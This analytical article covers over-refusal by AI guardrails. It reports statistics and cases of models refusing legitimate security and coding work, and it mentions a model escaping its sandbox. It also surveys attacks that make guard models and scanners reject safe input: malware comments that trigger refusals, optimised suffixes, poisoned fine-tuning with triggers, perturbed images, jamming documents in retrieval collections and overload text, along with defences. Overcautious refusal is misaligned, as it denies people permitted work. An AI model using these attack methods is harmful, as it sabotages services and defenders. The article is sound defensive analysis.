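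Other defences worked quickly. Endor Labs, the security company that published Raj's analysis, reported the six packages to PyPI, which quarantined them three to 23 minutes after release. The attackers had uploaded them with a tool that Python developers don't normally use, and the new versions had no matching changes in the projects' public source code. AI detection may also have worked against Hades. Socket credits its own AI malware detector with finding the first 37 files, though those files may not have contained the comment.

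Cohen also listed warning signs that can be detected without a language model. One was code that ran automatically during installation, in a package that supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and contain nothing to run. Socket's researchers, whom Schneier quoted, said that pattern-matching rules and checks on a program's behaviour still worked. Rewording the weapons text doesn't remove these signs, although an attacker could disguise some of them in other ways.

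The forbidden text can help reveal the malware. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable for a model to react to it, so a scanner can search for it. Such a search would produce some false positives, especially among biology packages that discuss dangerous pathogens for legitimate reasons.

### Is the guardrail or the scanner to blame?

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, argued that aggressive refusals create blind spots. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, makes a similar argument about security teams that use AI agents to investigate attacks. Defenders have an advantage because they need to notice an attacker only once, at any step of the attack. Bianco thinks badly designed guardrails are eroding this advantage, because a refusal can slow or halt an investigation. Sending the case to a person helps, but the attacker can use the delay to finish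 the attack. He wants security teams to set their own guardrails and to be able to suspend some of them with authorisation.

Guardrails also obstruct defenders when nobody has planted forbidden text. Scale Labs examined conversations in which defenders asked models for help with security work, and found that the models refused outright in 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis but zero for log analysis, which involves little language that sounds like an attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes a 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The main cloud model refused forensic requests about the incident.

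Other researchers put more of the blame on the scanner. Socket, in the analysis that Schneier quoted, says the comment works against "weak pipelines" that don't mark the file as untrusted content. ESET argues that no single language model should be able to declare code safe on its own, and that a missing answer should lead to further checks. Juraj Janosik, who heads the company's AI work, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells such layers, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the Hades case supports it.

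A simple calculation shows how much each side can do. Suppose a model catches a share *d* of malicious files when it answers, and the planted text makes it refuse in a share *r* of cases. If a second check catches a share *e* of the files on which the model refuses, the whole system catches

*d*(1 − *r*) + *re*.

With *d* at 90% and *r* at 50%, a scanner that treats every refusal as a clean result has an *e* of zero and catches 45% of the malware. If it sends the refused files to a second check that catches 80%, the total rises to 85%. The AI provider can improve the result by reducing *r*, and the scanner's operator by increasing *e*.

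Letting a file through after the model refuses to analyze it is the operator's mistake, and would be even if guardrails never misfired, because a model can fail to answer for other reasons. In Cloudflare's test, some of the most capable models returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained more than 1,000 planted comments. An automated system that needed a clear verdict to block a script would not have blocked those.

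But the scanner's operator can't recover the analysis lost to a refusal, and second checks become a burden if refusals are common. At the refusal rate Scale Labs reported for malware analysis, about a third of files would need a second check, even without an attacker. An automated sandbox might handle that many, but a small team of analysts could not. Scott-Railton and Bianco are therefore right that unnecessary refusals weaken security, even when operators handle every refusal correctly.

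Operators could also overcorrect by blocking every package the model refuses to analyze. Someone could then delay a rival's software by contributing a harmless-looking file that contains a comment about weapons, and the scanner would block the rival's next release.

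## Experiments that make guard models reject safe requests

A short string of nearly meaningless words can have the same effect on a guard model as the open question about weapons in the Hades malware's comment. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, showed this by measuring how often an attacker could get other people's harmless requests blocked. In one setting, adding about 40 characters to the end of each request made Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that anyone can download, block 98.8% of safe requests.

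### The attacker's goal and access

Many programs that use a language model wrap each request in a template, a standard piece of text stored in a settings file. An attacker who changes the template can add text to everything the user sends. Let *u* be a safe request, *t* the template and *f* the guard model, which gives 0 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe". The attacker wants an altered template *t*′, an altered guard model *f*′ or both, such that for every safe request *u*

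*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 and *f*′(*u* + *t*′) = 1.

An attacker who changes only the template leaves *f*′ equal to *f*, and one who changes only the model leaves *t*′ equal to *t*. Zhang and colleagues tested four levels of access:

- **Full access to the model.** The attacker can change the template and has the guard model's parameters, so can calculate which changes to the added text push the model towards "unsafe".
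- **Queries only.** The attacker can change the template but can learn about the model only by sending it requests and reading the answers.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning.** The attacker can't touch the user's computer but can plant examples in the data used to train the model further.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger.** The attacker plants examples that teach the model to refuse when a certain phrase is present, then adds that phrase to the template.

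The safe requests came from three public collections: Alpaca for short general questions, HumanEval for programming, and AGIEval for mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers used some of these requests to develop the added text and others to measure its effect. They repeated each experiment 20 times and averaged the results.

Their search started from an openly harmful request from HarmBench, a collection of such requests. Adding this request to a safe question already got the question blocked most of the time. The search then shortened and garbled the text while keeping it effective. The difficulty was therefore in making the text inconspicuous, which matters if the user might read the template. Someone who hides text in a file that nobody reads, as the Hades attackers did, can skip that step.

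### Results on Llama Guard and GPT models

The position of the added text greatly affected how many safe requests the guard models blocked. The table gives the percentage blocked when Zhang and colleagues developed the text to work on all types of task.

| Model | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
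| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The fixed-position figures apply to an attacker who has altered a template, because a template keeps its text in the same place. They are too high for someone who plants text in a document, because an application may put the document anywhere in the request.

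Without access to the parameters, the search produced shorter text, averaging about 12 characters instead of 37. Useful substitutes for words were hard to find, and the search mostly deleted words instead. An attacker who didn't care about length might therefore get better results than the "queries only" figures.

The attack worked best on short requests. Logic and programming questions often had more than 1,000 characters, while general questions usually had fewer than 300, so the longer questions contained more ordinary text to offset the text the attack added.

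When the researchers allowed only English words in the added text and banned a list of toxic ones, the text still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6% of requests, although it grew to about 49 characters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. During safety training, a model can learn to associate refusal with harmless cues that happen to appear in harmful requests. That paper is about models that answer questions, but guard models also learn from labelled examples and could pick up the same associations.

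Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its developers had paid too little attention to false positives. Better detection might instead explain the trend. The added text is a garbled remnant of a harmful request, so a guard model that had become better at recognising disguised requests might react to it more often.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because "reasoning models" work through a problem step by step, which makes meaningless additions less disruptive. This is only a hypothesis, and GPT-4o is a poor test of it because it is not a dedicated reasoning model. GPT-4o also had a different task from Llama Guard, which must label the message, so a few suspicious words can decide the outcome. GPT-4o could ignore those words and answer the user's question. The difference in task can't be the whole explanation,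 though, because Vicuna, an older chat model that also answers questions, refused 99.9% of safe requests when the attacker had full access to its parameters. The researchers could not try that version of the attack on GPT-4o because OpenAI keeps the model's parameters private.

An attacker could instead develop the text on an open model and hope it works on a private one. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of safe requests and Vicuna block 54.8%, but the original Llama Guard blocked only 27.8% and GPT-4o 0.7%.

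### Poisoned fine-tuning and the tested defences

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In the simpler poisoning attack, the planted examples paired safe questions with refusals. Ten of them made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of safe requests, whereas the SpamBayes attacks took a hundred or more messages. With 20 examples and a trigger phrase, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8%. GPT-4o was again much more resistant, refusing 2.3% without a trigger and 12.5% with one.

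The trigger can be an ordinary instruction that nobody would find suspicious in a template. Using a trigger also makes the poisoning harder to detect, because the planted examples teach the model to answer normally when the phrase is absent. A company that tested the model on a fixed set of questions without the phrase would probably notice nothing. The attacker needs access to the training data, such as through a job at the company, control of an outside fine-tuning service, or a published dataset that the company decides to use.

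Zhang and colleagues tried two defences against the full-access attack. One randomly altered the incoming text to try to break the attacker's addition. The other added text that the defender had optimised to counteract an attack. The attack still got at least 40% of safe requests blocked. The defences also made the guard model too inaccurate for ordinary use, since it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of safe ones with no attacker involved. The researchers also advised users to protect their computers against intrusion and phishing, and to check their templates by hand if many requests start to fail.

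### Images that carry a false accusation

Some guard models examine an image together with the text a user sends. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered harmless photographs so that guard models labelled them unsafe, though they still looked ordinary. In their scenario, the attacker posts the photographs online. A user downloads one, asks a service to remove its background, and gets a message that the image breaks the rules on violence.

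The attacker doesn't know what that person will ask. An earlier paper, *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), introduced a method that relied on sample questions to make the answering models themselves refuse. Shi and colleagues adapted this method to guard models. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, which reads images, it succeeded 96.5% of the time with the sample questions but 68.7% with realistic new ones.

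Their own method searches for the change to the image that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*L* = *L*<sub>decision</sub> + *λL*<sub>distill</sub>.

The first part, *L*<sub>decision</sub>, is small when the guard model labels the altered image "unsafe" when it is paired with a sample question. The second, *L*<sub>distill</sub>, is small when the guard model's internal representation of the image resembles its representations of many genuinely unsafe images. *λ* sets the weight of the second part. Using the first part alone tends to produce an image that works only with the sample questions. Adding the second makes the false alarm depend more on the image and less on what the user writes.

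The method succeeded 82% of the time with 50 unsafe reference images but only 38% with one, because a single image led it to copy incidental details such as colour and texture. Using more than ten sample questions brought almost no further gain.

The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They used photographs of everyday scenes from two public collections and had a language model write ten realistic requests for each, such as questions about the picture or instructions for editing it. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, it succeeded between 75.6% and 85.9% of the time, depending on the guard model and the collection. With a limit of 8, it succeeded between 70.4% and 80.6% of the time. The guard models flagged the unaltered photographs in at most 0.4% of cases.

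Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, based on sample pictures and a computed similarity score. The score got noticeably worse at the larger limit, so a careful viewer might spot some of the changes.

The attacker can also choose which violation the guard model reports by using reference images of only one kind. Attacks aimed at a violent-crime label made Llama Guard 3 Vision apply it to harmless photographs 80.6% of the time, and attacks aimed at a sex-related crime label succeeded 79.8% of the time. On LLaVA-Guard, the success rates for violence and sexual content were 76.7% and 77.3%. The choice of violation mattered in false reports to Instagram, and it could matter here too if a provider tracks each account's violations.

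Images made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the components that turn an image into numbers. They point out that a company attacking a competitor might welcome the low rate, since the images wouldn't affect its own guard model. But the low rate also means the attacker has to know which guard model the competitor uses and have a copy of it.

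Ordinary image processing gave little protection. At the smaller limit, the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 78.4% of the time. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, lowered this to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0%, and averaging neighbouring pixels to 61.4%. The 2024 study of refusals tried adding noise to images, cleaning up images, and training the model on altered images. All three weakened its attack, but they made the model less accurate, less efficient or both.

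### Documents planted in a search collection

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones before it answers. If outsiders can add to the collection, they can plant a document that makes the model decline to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this "jamming". They give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Models decline to answer so often that one more refusal looks normal, whereas fact-checking a wrong answer might expose the attacker.

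A planted document has to turn up in the search and then stop the system from answering. Shafran and colleagues put the user's expected question in the document, which got it retrieved more than 97% of the time. To stop the answer, they changed one word fragment at a time, keeping whichever change brought the system's response closest to a refusal. Across six small and medium-sized open models, planting one document per question blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. The documents were never retrieved for other test questions.

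Not all of these failures were false positives by a guardrail. The researchers tried to cause refusals on three grounds: the documents lacked the information, an answer might be harmful, or it might be misleading. They counted a question as blocked if the answer disappeared for any reason, so the figures don't show how often safety was the stated reason. Changing a guardrail would help only with the answers that the guardrail had blocked.

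Documents developed on the small models prevented answers to at most 13% of questions on larger ones such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. In a test of just ten questions, documents made specifically for a larger model prevented three answers on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These documents were designed to make the model say "I don't know" rather than refuse on safety grounds. Some of the larger models also blocked harmless questions without any attack. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's filter for sexual content blocked a question about where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place.

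Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, targeted the model's safety training more directly. They planted documents containing a forbidden request and wording meant to distract the model from the user's question. The attacker didn't need to query the system. With one document per question, the attack on GPT-4 stopped 79% of the answers in one set of questions but only about 25% in each of two others. On GPT-3.5, the figures were 95%, 69% and 45%. The planted document usually appeared among the search results in all three sets, so most of the difference between sets came from how the model responded to it.

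Suo and colleagues stress that the attacker has to plant very little text. In many of their tests, they blocked more than 60% of the target questions by adding texts equal to between 0.015% and 0.112% of the collection. In a collection of 5.2 million texts, the smaller share is still nearly 800 documents. Planting that many would be a lot of work for someone who wanted to block thousands of different questions, but a person trying to suppress one news story might need only a handful.

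Some of the same defences had opposite effects in the two studies. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the user's question, their attack blocked no more than 16% of questions. Rewording slightly raised the success rate of Suo and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5, from 95% to 97%. Retrieving more documents weakened Shafran's attack but strengthened Suo's. The likely reason is that Shafran's attack uses gibberish tuned by trial and error to one exact input, while Suo's uses a forbidden request in plain language, which means the same thing whatever text surrounds it.

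Both kinds of document stood out in a perplexity check, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Shafran and colleagues' planted documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary ones. Both teams expected that attackers could write more natural text. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that using a perplexity check to screen requests led to very high refusal rates on one set of safe prompts.

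### Overloading a guardrail instead of misleading it

An overload attack keeps a guardrail so busy that it can't decide in time, whereas a false-positive attack makes it decide wrongly.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that imitated a safety checklist in web pages and files read by AI agents. Guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict treated the checklist as part of their task and worked through it at length. Text developed on one small open guard model made seven other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, write 13 to 63 times as much as usual when they served as guardrails. The attack carried over between models far better than the altered images did, probably because it exploited their shared tendency to follow instructions. In the worst case, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long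 as normal.

A time limit doesn't solve the problem. The researchers gave a shopping agent ten tasks on a test website. Without an attack, it completed five. They then planted the text and limited each check to 30 seconds. When the system failed closed, blocking actions if their checks timed out, the guardrail blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. When the system failed open, allowing those actions instead, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment that no guardrail had reviewed.

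The same text can also mislead the guardrail. In a test with a coding agent, some planted files caused it to rate legitimate actions as high-risk, which it never did without those files.

### Who could carry out these attacks?

An attacker can realistically have full access to a guard model if the service uses one that anyone can download, but not if the model is private. Text or images made on a different model will probably fail against a private one. It is hard to say whether a service could stop the attack by fine-tuning its copy of an open guard model, but the 65.8% success rate between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 2 suggests that related models can share a weakness.

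Altering a user's template is a less convincing way to start the attack, because an attacker who can rewrite files on the user's computer could do worse things, such as stealing the requests. Zhang and colleagues reply that their attack is harder to notice than shutting the program down. They demonstrated it on AnythingLLM, a tool for building applications on language models. A public database listed 46 security flaws in the tool, most involving access to files. They also suggest routes that need less access, such as publishing a useful-looking template for people to copy, or controlling a file that an agent adds to its requests.

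Posting altered images is easy, but it's a poor way to hurt a particular company. The attacker has to guess which guard model the company uses and then wait for its customers to upload the images. A shop's customers are more likely to upload their own photographs or the shop's, which the attacker can't normally change.

Planting a document takes the least access, since anyone can post a review or publish a web page. Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact question, which is reasonable if a company always sends the same standard questions. But their trial-and-error method would be laborious on a real service. Blocking a single question took an average of 160 rounds with about 32 trial documents each, or roughly 5,000 queries. The service would also have to add each new version to its collection before the attacker could test it. Suo and colleagues avoided this work,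 but their attack works only if a retrieved document distracts the model from the user's question.

Many of the highest figures come from models that newer ones have replaced. Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and the tests on OpenAI's models used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Old guard models may stay in use longer than old chatbots, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it. The results for Llama Guard 3 could still matter to some services, but they are weak evidence about the private guardrails of the largest AI companies.

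In later tests on program code, models seemed more resistant. Rao and colleagues hid text that resembled an attack in ten code samples and asked two small, older coding models to analyse each sample three times. Each model refused in fewer than half of its 30 answers. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, ignored inactive forbidden text but refused to help with readable functions that behaved like malware. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to help with those functions in all three runs. But when he disguised the same kind of code to make it hard to read, Opus 4.6 treated the job as forensic work and decoded all of it. Obviously malicious code could therefore be more likely to provoke a refusal than a stray sentence about weapons.

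Making a model more resistant to attack doesn't help if a separate detector blocks the request first. *BASIS* (2026) examined prompt injection, in which planted text tries to give a model new instructions. In one test, researchers planted instructions in 500 texts that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to classify as positive or negative. Under the weakest version of the prompt, 322 of the 500 attacks failed to change the model's behavior. Under the two strongest versions, all 500 failed. A detector designed to reject every text containing an injection would still have blocked nearly all of these failed attacks, even though they were harmless. An attacker who only wants to stop the answer can therefore succeed with an instruction that the model would have ignored.

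*BASIS* proposes a detector that predicts whether the model would follow the planted instruction, and blocks the text only if it would. The detector reduced unnecessary blocks to between 6.2% and 12.4% under the weaker prompts, and to 0.2% or less under the strongest.

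## Which technical defences carry over to language models

Defences that limit the damage from a wrong block carry over to language models better than defences that try to prevent one. An antivirus company can keep a list of files it must never block and recognise each one exactly, but nobody can list every harmless request or document that a chatbot might receive.

### Testing on harmless requests

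Antivirus companies check new signatures against large collections of clean files. The counterpart for a language model is an over-refusal benchmark, a set of harmless prompts that may sound dangerous. The widely used XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to "smash" an exam next week.

The older benchmarks are now almost too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 5,914 harmless prompts from public collections and found that six models refused very few of the prompts from the classic sets. It recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals. A benchmark that ignored the classifiers' blocks could give a model a perfect score even if a guard model stopped the same prompts in the live service.

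Some models do much worse on speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio on harmless queries that seemed harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when the queries came with a written description of the background.

A model with a perfect benchmark score could still wrongly refuse many requests. If it answers all of *n* prompts drawn at random from harmless traffic, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 5,914 prompts this is 0.05%, or about 5,000 wrong blocks a day at the imaginary service with 10 million requests. Benchmark prompts aren't a random sample, though, and developers can train on them because they are public.

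Clean-file testing partly carries over to language models. It would catch a guardrail error as serious as McAfee's signature that flagged svchost.exe, but it can't cover a request that nobody thought to include. Microsoft's file collections probably had a similar gap in 2013, though an antivirus company can at least add a missing program after learning of it.

### What the published rates measure

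Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on artificial examples, which are generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that held up well against thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but refused almost half of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a successor that refused about 1 query in 2,000.

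| Safeguard | Published rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | About 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, same subject matter | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without it | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% refused | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |
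| Claude Fable 5's safeguards at launch | Triggered in less than 5% | Sessions |

Anthropic gave the last figure when it released Fable 5. It looks far worse than the one above it, partly because a session can contain many queries. If sessions averaged 20 queries and each query had the same independent chance of being blocked, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. The 0.38-point increase is a rough estimate because it represents only 19 conversations in the sample.

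Most of these figures also include correct refusals. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the successor's false-positive rate.

The successor keeps its refusal rate low by checking suspicious exchanges twice. A probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, monitors every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger guard model. The system then combines the two scores. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the guard model and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe flagged. Testers also found serious ways past the system at a lower rate than for any of the earlier versions in the comparison, with one in about 198,000 attempts.

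The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring word fragments, so one odd fragment can't trigger a block by itself. That should help against a stray word, but a planted paragraph about weapons would keep the average high.

A guardrail's average block rate over all traffic can hide a subject on which it blocks far more than usual, as Fable 5's results on graduate-level science questions showed. The average can also hide a single blocked question. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model, although the question soon got a normal answer.

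An average says even less about an input that an attacker has chosen. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of harmless traffic that consists of the input *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the guardrail blocks it. The average false-positive rate is

Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

If nobody sent the attacker's text while the provider was measuring, its *p*(*x*) was zero, so the guardrail could block that text every time without changing the average. Error rates on ordinary and attacker-altered inputs can differ widely. In Shi and colleagues' tests, guard models accepted nearly all the original photographs but flagged most of the altered versions.

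A more useful number would be the share of harmless requests that testers can get blocked by adding a limited amount of text where an outsider could put it. The experiments on Llama Guard measured something close to this. Providers could publish this figure alongside the ordinary false-positive rate, although it would cover only the attacks their testers tried.

### Exact fingerprints and independent verdicts

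After the 2013 attack, Microsoft replaced a weak checksum with SHA-1 so that a signature for one file would not match another. Exact fingerprints are just as useful to a language-model service that needs to recognise identical text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says its system stores a fingerprint of a conversation after a block so that it can send the next message straight to the replacement model. Exact matching would also suit a test string that worked only when it was the whole first message.

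Matching exact fingerprints carries over to language models for test strings and record-keeping, but not for a guardrail's main job, which is to classify text by its meaning. Two requests for the same weapon may have hardly a word in common, and a news report may share many words with both.

Independent verdicts are harder to obtain. Antivirus vendors shared mistakes by copying verdicts, but guard models can go wrong together without any copying, because they may share a base model or training data. Suppose two guard models each wrongly block a share *f* of harmless requests, and a service blocks a request only if both object. The service then wrongly blocks

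*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If *f* is 1%, the result is 0.01% with no correlation and about 0.5% with a correlation of one half, which is 50 times as much. Requiring agreement also has a price: two independent models that each catch 90% of harmful requests would both object to only 81%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that checks of different kinds make more independent errors than checks of the same kind. Their probe and a separate guard model agreed less about jailbreak attempts than two separate guard models did, even though all of them learned from much the same data. The test used harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about false positives. Encouragingly, text tuned to fool one guard model often fails on an unrelated one, but a plain request for help with a weapon can trigger all of them.

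A model is a poor source of a second opinion on its own work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after it answered. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. The method takes little extra compute because it reuses the conversation the model has already processed, but this also means that a planted passage that misled the model during the conversation is still there during the assessment.

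Independent verdicts carry over in part, provided that somebody measures how often the checks are wrong together.

### Apple's photo-matching design

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos being uploaded to iCloud. It would require several kinds of corroboration before anyone was accused. The iPhone would compute a "NeuralHash" of each photo, a fingerprint designed to stay the same when the image was resized or compressed, and compare it with the fingerprints of known images.

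A single match would have had no consequence, because Apple could not have decrypted any matching results until an account had about 30 matches. A second, different matcher on Apple's servers would then have checked small copies of the images, and a person would have looked at them before Apple closed the account and reported it.

The threshold gave strong protection against accidental matches. Apple assumed one false match per million photographs. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photographs would expect 0.1 false matches, and the chance of getting 30 would be negligible if the errors were independent. An attacker could get past the threshold by making 30 altered pictures and getting the victim to save them. Apple included the second matcher to guard against this, and kept it on its servers so that attackers couldn't test pictures against it.

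Within weeks, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints. The second matcher and the reviewer could still catch these false matches. But critics pointed out that an attacker could alter legal pornography to create a match, and a reviewer looking at a small copy might mistake it for abuse. They also objected to any scanning on people's own phones, and warned that governments could demand that Apple use the system to search for political material. Better protection against false positives would not have answered these last two objections. Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

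This kind of corroboration suits an AI provider's decisions about accounts, because the provider can wait for several flags, run a different check and ask a person to review the case before it suspends someone. It doesn't suit decisions about whether to answer a single message, because the provider can't wait for 30 matches first.

The flags also have to come from different events. An application that keeps resending a conversation containing one planted web page could collect 30 flags in an afternoon, all from the same paragraph. Counting each source of text once would prevent this.

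### New training data

The Reject On Negative Impact defence tested each message before a spam filter learned from it. Retraining a large language model for every new example would take far too much computation, but a developer can measure refusals of harmless prompts before and after adding a batch of data.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that even well-meant training data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on different mixtures of general and safety examples, then tested it on XSTest. False refusals rose from 63% with no safety examples to 84% when safety examples made up 40% of the mixture. The safety examples repeated the same stock refusals, and the researchers argue that the model learned these phrases too well. A change to the training method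 cut false refusals by more than 35 percentage points.

This check carries over in part. A model that refuses 63% of harmless prompts from the start does not represent commercial models well, but the experiment still shows that a simple comparison can detect a broad change. The comparison would miss poisoning that works only when a particular phrase is present, much as the spam defence missed attacks on a single message.

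A developer may also measure the false positives and accept them. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

### Reputation and trusted accounts

Antivirus products consider a file's reputation, and mail services consider a sender's. AI providers have begun to assign trust to user accounts. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered approved paying customers three levels of access. This should reduce false positives for security professionals, whose legitimate work can look exactly like an attack.

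Approving customers protects less against planted content, because an approved customer, though probably honest, can still ask a model to read a web page or program that contains it. Approval for cybersecurity work may not help with the Hades comment either, since that comment was about biological and nuclear weapons.

Account trust can also hurt the victim. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to consider slowing down or banning users who repeatedly try to get around the guardrails, and gives repeated refusals of the same kind as an example of a sign. This is sensible if the user wrote the text that triggered the refusals, but not if it came from a stranger's document. Reputation therefore carries over only in part, and only if the provider tracks who supplied the text.

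### Silent trials, staged release and rollback

After one bad update crashed millions of machines, CrowdStrike began sending rule updates to a small group of computers first. A guardrail's developer can go further by running a new version that only records what it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure by doing this for a month on real traffic.

Withdrawing a bad version should also be easier than it was for McAfee. Most large language models run on the provider's own computers, so nobody has to visit 50,000 machines. Guard models that customers have downloaded are an exception, because each customer has to replace their own copy.

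Language model users have less control over updates, though. A cautious McAfee customer could wait a few days before installing new signatures. Mike Loukides, who follows technology trends for O'Reilly Radar, had used Claude for a couple of months to make a daily digest of technology news when Sonnet 5's safeguards began blocking the task. The likely cause was a description of one website as a source of "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". He had changed nothing and could not go back to the previous day's guardrail.

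Anthropic started Fable 5's biology filter with a very broad block and narrowed it later, the opposite order from a cautious antivirus update. This limits misuse while developers learn, but early users get most of the false positives. Anthropic trained the June 2026 update to the cybersecurity filter under more pressure, in about two weeks while US export controls kept the model offline. The update was meant to stop a reported way around the safeguards. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more blocks than Opus 5.

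Silent trials, staged release and rollback carry over well as defences against mistakes in the guardrail itself. They give little warning of a planned attack, because an attacker can wait until the new version is in general use.

### Undoing a wrong block

Quarantine limits the harm from an antivirus false positive because the owner can restore the file. Users also need a way to recover from a blocked conversation. The service can remove the passage that caused the block, pass the request to another model, or at least keep the rest of the session usable.

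Loukides had none of these at first. He rewrote the description, but the original session kept repeating the error message whatever he typed, and would not even save his corrected file to GitHub, a code storage service. A new session ran the same task without trouble, but without the accumulated context.

Removing the right passage is difficult if the refusal doesn't identify it. An application could split a long document in half and test each half, as Wressnegger and colleagues did to find virus signatures. If one of 64 passages caused the block, six rounds of halving would find it. But this produces several more refusals, and the customer may have to pay for some of them. Someone trying to get around the guardrail could also use the same method to learn what it detects.

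Switching to another model lets the work continue, usually with some loss of quality. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that, in a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the loss. The switch can also last beyond the request that caused it. If an application has fallbacks enabled, Anthropic's system keeps sending the conversation to the replacement model for about an hour. In the chat product, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

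Reversible quarantine carries over to language models and does not require major advances in detection. An application can save the conversation before it reads any external text, then return to that point if that text causes a refusal.

### Judging the request separately from the content

A virus scanner's result normally applies to a specific file. But if a guardrail checks only whether its input as a whole contains something dangerous, anyone who supplies part of that input can cause a refusal.

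A guardrail that separated the request from the content would check whether the user is asking for something harmful, whether the file contains a request of its own, and whether the answer would give anyone dangerous help. It would treat a weapons request inside a file as information about the file, and would block the exchange only if the user's request or the model's answer was harmful.

Developers can already supply part of the information this requires. Anthropic advises them to put outside content only in "tool results", the part of a conversation that holds what a search or another program returns. It also advises them to say where the content came from and to encode it as JSON, a data format that clearly marks where each piece of text starts and ends. An attacker then can't fake the end of a file and add text that passes for the user's instructions. Cohen similarly recommends putting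 a suspect file in a clearly fenced block and telling the model that everything inside is under analysis.

These measures help a model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results, but a separate guardrail may not make the same distinction. Claude's old refusal string, for example, triggered refusals even when it appeared in outside content. No published test shows how often labelling a file in this way stops a commercial guardrail from wrongly flagging it.

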